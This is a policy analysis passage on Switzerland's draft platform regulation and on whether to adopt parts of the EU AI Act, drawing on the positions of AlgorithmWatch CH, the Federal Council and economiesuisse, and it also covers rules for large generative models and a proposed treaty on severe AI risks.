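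Under the draft, published in English as OFCOM's *Federal Act on Communication Platforms and Search Engines*, a platform that removes a post must tell the user why, and whether it used automated means and which ones. The user can appeal free of charge, and a qualified person must supervise the appeal. If the appeal fails, the user can go to an outside settlement body, mostly at the platform's expense, though the body's proposals are not binding. These rights are close to those Müller and Pannatier want for people subject to automated decisions by an authority.

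The draft would also require platforms to let users report nine kinds of suspected offence, such as threats and incitement to hatred. Both platforms and search engines would have to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, and keep a public archive of advertisements. Every year they would have to publish an assessment of the risks they pose to fundamental rights, public debate, elections and health. Researchers and independent civil society organisations doing scientific work could apply to OFCOM for access to data. The position paper had also called for journalists to have access, but the draft does not mention them.

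economiesuisse (2026) supported this approach because it concentrates on procedures for enforcing existing law and does not restrict lawful speech. That reasoning has a wider application than the federation gives it. If binding procedures are justified where people cannot enforce their rights against a platform, the same argument supports notice and eased proof for the job applicant, at least where existing law already forbids the discrimination.

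In *Gemeinsam für konstruktive digitale Räume* (2026), a joint statement of 29 January, AlgorithmWatch CH, Digitale Gesellschaft, Stiftung für Konsumentenschutz and Opendata.ch also backed the bill but asked for additions. Their first request, headed "Keine Rechtslücken für KI" ("No legal gaps for AI"), was for the law to cover AI built into platforms and search engines, such as the chatbot Grok on X and Google's AI mode. They also pointed out that the draft required platforms to assess risks but not to reduce them, so a platform could identify itself as a danger to public health and do nothing about it.

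The Federal Council announced its changes in October 2026. Hediger, in *Bundesrat will Jugendschutz ausbauen*, describes them for the trade magazine Computerworld.

| Request of January 2026 | Draft of October 2025 | Change announced in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover AI in platforms and search engines | No express mention in the scope | AI search engines expressly covered |
| Duty to reduce risks | Assessment only | Duty to reduce risks for minors |
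| No personalised advertising for minors | No ban | Ban on advertising to minors based on profiling |
| No advertising based on sensitive data | No ban | None reported |
| Feeds not designed to maximise attention | One option without profiling | None reported |
| Simpler access to data | Application to OFCOM | None reported |

The government will also let users report any content they suspect is illegal. In a comment article for Bilanz, *Plattformregulierung* (2026), the journalist Olivia Ruffiner welcomed the protection of minors but called the revised bill weak and saw a large gap in its rules on risk.

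The changes overlap with the campaign's requests, but that does not show that the campaign caused them. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung*, in an October 2026 update, reports 136 consultation responses in favour, 53 against, 13 neutral and 12 without an opinion. Twenty-two cantons were in favour, while Google and Meta were opposed. The government had itself asked respondents about the protection of minors and the reporting procedure, two of the areas it then changed. The four groups may have had some influence on the AI changes, but AI answers had also become an ordinary part of web search.

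The change on AI may be smaller than it sounds, because Netzwoche's article and Hediger's both describe it as adding AI search engines, although Netzwoche's introduction speaks of AI platforms. The draft didn't define a search engine, so it may already have covered Google's AI mode. The law would still not apply to an AI search service with fewer than about 900,000 monthly users in Switzerland. Whether it would cover Grok is less certain, because Grok is a chatbot inside a social network. The reporting procedure applies to any content that users see on a platform, which could include an unlawful post by Grok, but neither the draft nor the announced changes mention such chatbots. The government has until the end of June 2027 to send Parliament a bill that settles this.

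## Should Switzerland copy the EU AI Act?

The EU has a dedicated AI law that covers chatbots such as Grok, whether or not they are part of a social network. Switzerland has no such law, and AlgorithmWatch CH has not asked for one, though its reasons differ from the government's. But in 2026 Müller made a demand that Switzerland could hardly meet without borrowing from EU law.

### How the Act works

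The EU AI Act treats AI mainly as a product. Makers of toys and lifts have long had to show that their goods meet EU safety rules before selling them, and the Act extends that method to software. Most of its duties depend on what a system is for.

The Act bans a few uses outright, among them social scoring, most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet. High-risk systems are legal but carry most of the duties. Some are part of products that already need an outside safety test, such as many medical devices. The others appear on a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must:

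- assess the risks and reduce them
- check the training data for errors and bias
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs
- design the system so that a person can oversee it
- make sure that it is accurate and secure enough for its purpose

The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, which means showing that the system meets these requirements. For recruitment software and most other listed uses, the provider does this alone. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for products that already needed an outside test. The provider signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, and systems for most of the listed uses also go into an EU database. Organisations that use the system have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning a competent person to oversee it.

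The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the European Commission's original proposal, describes two tiers of rules in slides for the Swiss association digitalswitzerland (Mazzini, 2025). All providers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risks" must also assess and mitigate those risks, report incidents and secure the model against attack. A model falls into this higher tier if its training took at least 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) or if the EU's AI Office designates it.

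The EU has brought the Act into force in stages and changed the timetable. More of it took effect in early August 2026, but the EU postponed other important rules, Bergt (2026) reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* for the German newspaper taz.

| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned uses | In force since February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | In force for new models since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
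| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and marking AI-generated content | In force for new systems since August 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Postponed; the Commission's 2025 proposal set final dates of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The part of the Act closest to AlgorithmWatch CH's main concern covers software that helps decide about applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants. That part does not yet bind anyone, so for now the Act does hardly more for a rejected applicant in Munich than for one in Zurich.

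### Müller's view of the Act

Müller gave her fullest assessment in an interview with Democracy Technologies while governments were still negotiating the AI convention. She called the Act's name misleading because it suggests a law covering everything about AI. She described it as a product safety law meant to harmonise the EU market, under which AI gets the same CE mark as "child car seats and hair dryers". Product safety law normally protects health and safety, and Müller doubted that such a technical method could also protect fundamental rights.

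Her main objection is that the Act concentrates on providers and what they can do technically. She thought this "very important", but the harm a system causes depends heavily on where and how people use it, so she saw limits to risk classes that the law fixes in advance. The same ranking program could be fairly harmless if it only orders the applications a recruiter reads, but do great damage if it filters applicants out automatically. The Act partly addresses this by classifying systems by intended use and giving users duties too, so her point applies more to the law's balance than to its structure.

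She also worried about the definition of AI. Programs that detect benefit fraud or score borrowers are sometimes quite simple, and she was unsure how many the Act would cover. This concern went back at least to a law journal article in which Müller (2022) wrote about automated decision-making systems and called "artificial intelligence" a catchword.

Even so, Müller defended much of what campaigners had won. Unlike the Commission's first draft, the Act requires fundamental rights impact assessments when public authorities use AI for high-risk purposes, and its database will show where authorities use such systems as well as which ones are on sale. She was less happy with the bans, which member states had weakened with exceptions.

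The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch had pressed for stricter enforcement from the start. In the title of its 2021 submission, it urged the EU to live up to its own ambitions on governance and enforcement. Müller cited that submission in the expert statement on the draft Act that she made to the Bundestag for the organisation. Enforcement still depends largely on national law. In March 2026, Sombetzki (2026), also representing the Berlin organisation, told the Bundestag that Germany's bill to implement the Act lacked a national register showing where the state uses AI. Such a register is one of AlgorithmWatch CH's central demands in Switzerland, so copying the Act would not by itself meet that demand.

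### No single AI law

In its November 2024 position paper, AlgorithmWatch CH says a single AI law is "hardly" the right way to protect fundamental rights, democracy and sustainability together. It proposes targeted changes in several fields of law and sectors, alongside rules that apply across sectors, such as data protection and the ban on discrimination. Lawmakers would first examine what existing statutes cover and then fill the gaps. AlgorithmWatch CH wants the rules to apply based on a system's effects rather than a technical definition of AI, and it says Parliament should not leave too much of their content to standards bodies.

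This last point counts against copying the Act closely. If a provider follows a recognised European standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Engineers need the detail that standards provide, but a standard on how much bias is acceptable in recruitment software would also settle a political question, and mostly industry representatives would decide it.

The paper neither endorses nor rejects adopting the Act. Its only request about EU law, in a footnote on product safety and liability, is that Switzerland examine how to ensure compatibility. This has some urgency because a new EU directive that makes manufacturers liable for defective software as well as physical goods applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

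AlgorithmWatch CH is close to the Federal Council on the form of regulation. The Federal Council also declined to copy the Act and prefers to change existing laws, and their proposed cross-sector rules cover some of the same subjects. But the Federal Council wants few such rules and would rely on voluntary commitments for much of the rest. AlgorithmWatch CH wants statutory duties that also cover the makers of large models, environmental effects and market power. These would include competition rules that stop dominant companies from favouring their own services.

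Their reasons also differ. The government feared burdens on business and new trade barriers, while Müller thinks a product law is too narrow to protect people's rights. AlgorithmWatch CH opposes a single AI law but supports much of what the EU's contains.

### Can sectoral law set conditions for market entry?

In June 2026, Heimann asked Müller how to break the power of the large technology companies. Müller said that AI companies should have to meet conditions before their products reach the market. She also wanted publicly funded AI research, so that those companies would not be the only source of AI products. Conditions before sale are still a form of product regulation, an option the Federal Council rejected in 2025.

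Sectoral law can regulate AI in sectors that already control products before sale. Medical devices and vehicles need approval or a conformity check in Switzerland, and lawmakers could add requirements for AI to those procedures. Switzerland could also use public purchasing. If authorities have to set conditions when they buy software, as AlgorithmWatch CH proposes, suppliers that don't meet them can't sell to the state, though they can still sell to everyone else.

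Recruitment is harder, because employment law regulates employers, not their software suppliers. Parliament could forbid employers to use ranking software that nobody has tested for discrimination. Suppliers would then have to test it or lose their market, which is almost a condition for market entry. This would work reasonably well for one field. But the problems are similar in every sector, though OFCOM noted that their relative importance varies, so covering lending, insurance, housing and education as well would mean writing much the same rule five times.

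The method fails for general-purpose models. A model that drafts letters, answers medical questions and writes software belongs to no single sector, and its developer may not know what customers will use it for. Any condition on releasing such a model therefore has to apply across sectors. The 2024 paper allows for such horizontal rules, but they are incompatible with the government's plan for a bill aimed mainly at those who use or offer AI. Müller's demand thus requires at least one piece of product regulation, even if Switzerland never passes an AI act.

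### A Swiss firm that sells in both markets

Suppose a firm in Winterthur makes software that ranks job applicants and sells it to employers in Switzerland and Germany.

| | Sale to a Swiss employer today | Sale to a German employer once the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | No AI-specific check | Risk assessment, data checks, documentation, conformity assessment, CE mark and registration |
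| Outside test | None | None for this use |
| Local presence | Not an issue | An authorised representative in the EU |
| After the sale | Contract and liability law | The same kinds of law, plus monitoring and reports of serious incidents |

Switzerland already has some liability rules that cover AI, though these apply only after something has gone wrong. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that contract law governs warranties for the software and that general tort law makes a firm liable for harm it causes through fault. The Product Liability Act is stricter but covers injury and property damage, so it would not help an applicant who was turned down for a job.

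The Act binds every provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so the firm would have to do the work in the German column with or without a Swiss copy. The Act can apply even if the firm has no German customer. If a Zurich company uses the software to choose staff for its Munich office, the results take effect in the EU. Once the firm had met the EU requirements, it could sell the same version in Switzerland at little extra cost. Competitors that sell only in Switzerland, many of them presumably small, would bear the full cost of a copy.

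EU acceptance of Swiss product tests, the usual export argument for alignment, would do little for this firm, which needs no outside test and would save at most the cost of its EU representative. It would matter more to a maker of AI-assisted medical devices, but matching EU law does not guarantee it. Switzerland had already aligned its medical device rules with the EU's when, in 2021, the EU declined to update the recognition agreement for that sector during a wider dispute about its relations with Switzerland. Swiss manufacturers then lost their easier access to the EU market.

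### The case for alignment

Aligning with the EU AI Act makes more sense as a way to protect people in Switzerland than as a way to help exporters. Swiss customers will often receive software tested for the EU market, but no Swiss authority could demand the test results under an AI law or order a correction. A maker could also sell Swiss employers an older or cheaper version that it could not sell in Germany. While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act and the DSA, AlgorithmWatch CH wrote in *EU’s AI Act and DSA negotiations in full swing* that the bills were relevant to Switzerland too.

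Shared rules would also save companies from learning two systems. economiesuisse opposes a Swiss version of the Act but still wants an "EU-compatible" Swiss approach. "Compatible" can mean only that Swiss law doesn't contradict the Act, and a Swiss law that added no product duties would meet that standard.

Copying the Act, however, would require Switzerland to write much more law than the Federal Office of Justice found necessary for ratifying the AI convention. For AI in medical devices or machinery, Switzerland could amend product rules that it already keeps close to the EU's. But it has no product law to amend for recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses, so Parliament would need to pass a new statute, with an authority to supervise the market and a way of following each EU revision.

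The postponement of the high-risk duties strengthens this objection. If Switzerland had copied the Act in 2025, it would already have had to decide whether to follow the EU's delay. Waiting does little harm as long as those duties do not apply in the EU either, but this will change when the postponement ends, around the time a Swiss law could take effect. A selective approach therefore looks better than copying the Act or doing nothing. Switzerland would adopt the EU's requirements where the same suppliers serve both markets, and write its own rules for the people who use the systems.

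### Makers of large generative models

If Switzerland copies only parts of the EU AI Act, the best candidate is its rules on large generative models, which produce text, images, sound or video. AlgorithmWatch CH became concerned about these models partly through its own research, which found before the 2023 federal elections that chatbots very often gave false, misleading or outdated answers to important questions. Chatbots have changed a great deal since, so this is weak evidence of their accuracy today, but the paper's demands do not depend on a particular error rate.

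| Subject | What AlgorithmWatch CH wants | What the EU AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Providers assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and disclose what they have done | Assessment and mitigation, only for models with systemic risks |
| After harm | Providers have to show that they did enough to prevent it | Incident reports for models with systemic risks; no rule on the burden of proof |
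| Copyright | Respect for copyright | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| Companies that build on a model | Fair contracts and terms of use | Information about the model |
| Users | Notice that they are dealing with AI, and effective remedies, including collective ones | Notice, and a right to complain to an authority |
| Researchers | Adequate access to data | No general right of access |
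| Environment | Providers measure, disclose and reduce the effects | Energy use recorded in the documentation |

Müller listed the Act's provision on energy among its gains in Democracy Technologies, though the documentation goes only to authorities who request it, not to the public. The widest gap is in what happens after someone is harmed, which the Act leaves to liability law. If developers had to justify their precautions, an injured person would no longer need to prove a fault inside a system that only the developer can inspect.

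AlgorithmWatch CH's demands also fit poorly with its principle that rules should depend on a system's effects, not its technology. "Large generative AI systems" is a technical category, and the paper does not define "large". The EU bases its threshold on the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can at least tell whether the threshold applies.

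Switzerland would also have trouble imposing demanding rules of its own on American or Chinese developers, because it is a small market for them. Duties that match the EU's would add almost no work for them, because they have already written the documents. Requiring them to give a Swiss authority the same risk assessments would be a modest form of the market condition Müller asked for. The additional demands, especially the burden of proof, could go into Swiss liability law, where the paper already calls for compatibility with the EU.

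### Present harms and severe risks

Müller and Pannatier open their paper by saying that there is "often speculation" about AI's future opportunities and challenges, while its use already affects people. Their demands accordingly concern discrimination, public debate, working conditions and corporate power. The demands do not mention the possibility that very capable systems could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

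Müller kept this emphasis in 2026. In Steiger and Von Gunten's *KI* (2026), a podcast episode recorded at a legal conference in Zurich, she said that she found the technology fascinating and that the concentration of power in a few companies frightened her more. She added that AI was a product many people earn money from, not a force of nature.

That autumn Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat from Schaffhausen, and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion in the National Council, with support from members of all parliamentary groups. According to Inside IT, it would instruct the Federal Council to use the Geneva summit to start work on a treaty to control severe risks from particularly powerful AI. The treaty should be as ambitious as possible and binding under international law. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November.

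Rösti had indicated the government's preference in July, when, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026), he said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal". Less than two weeks after news of the rejection, the Green National Council member Gerhard Andrey responded in a column for Inside IT. His *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026) argued that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo, because AI systems were growing more powerful within weeks and months. Parliament can still adopt the motion against the government's wishes, but both chambers would have to agree soon enough for diplomats to prepare something before June.

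The word "speculation" was easier to defend in November 2024 than it is now. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks, which the accompanying code of practice says include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Müller's emphasis on present harm still suits a national bill, because Swiss courts and authorities can act against a discriminatory employer. A small country can do little alone about a dangerous model trained abroad, which is why the motion calls for a treaty.

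Both concerns involve the same few developers. Requiring them to assess and reduce risks could address both, provided lawmakers draft the requirement more broadly than AlgorithmWatch CH did. Its wording covers risks to fundamental rights and democracy. A lawyer could argue that this includes biological weapons, which threaten the right to life, but a developer could easily argue for a narrower reading.
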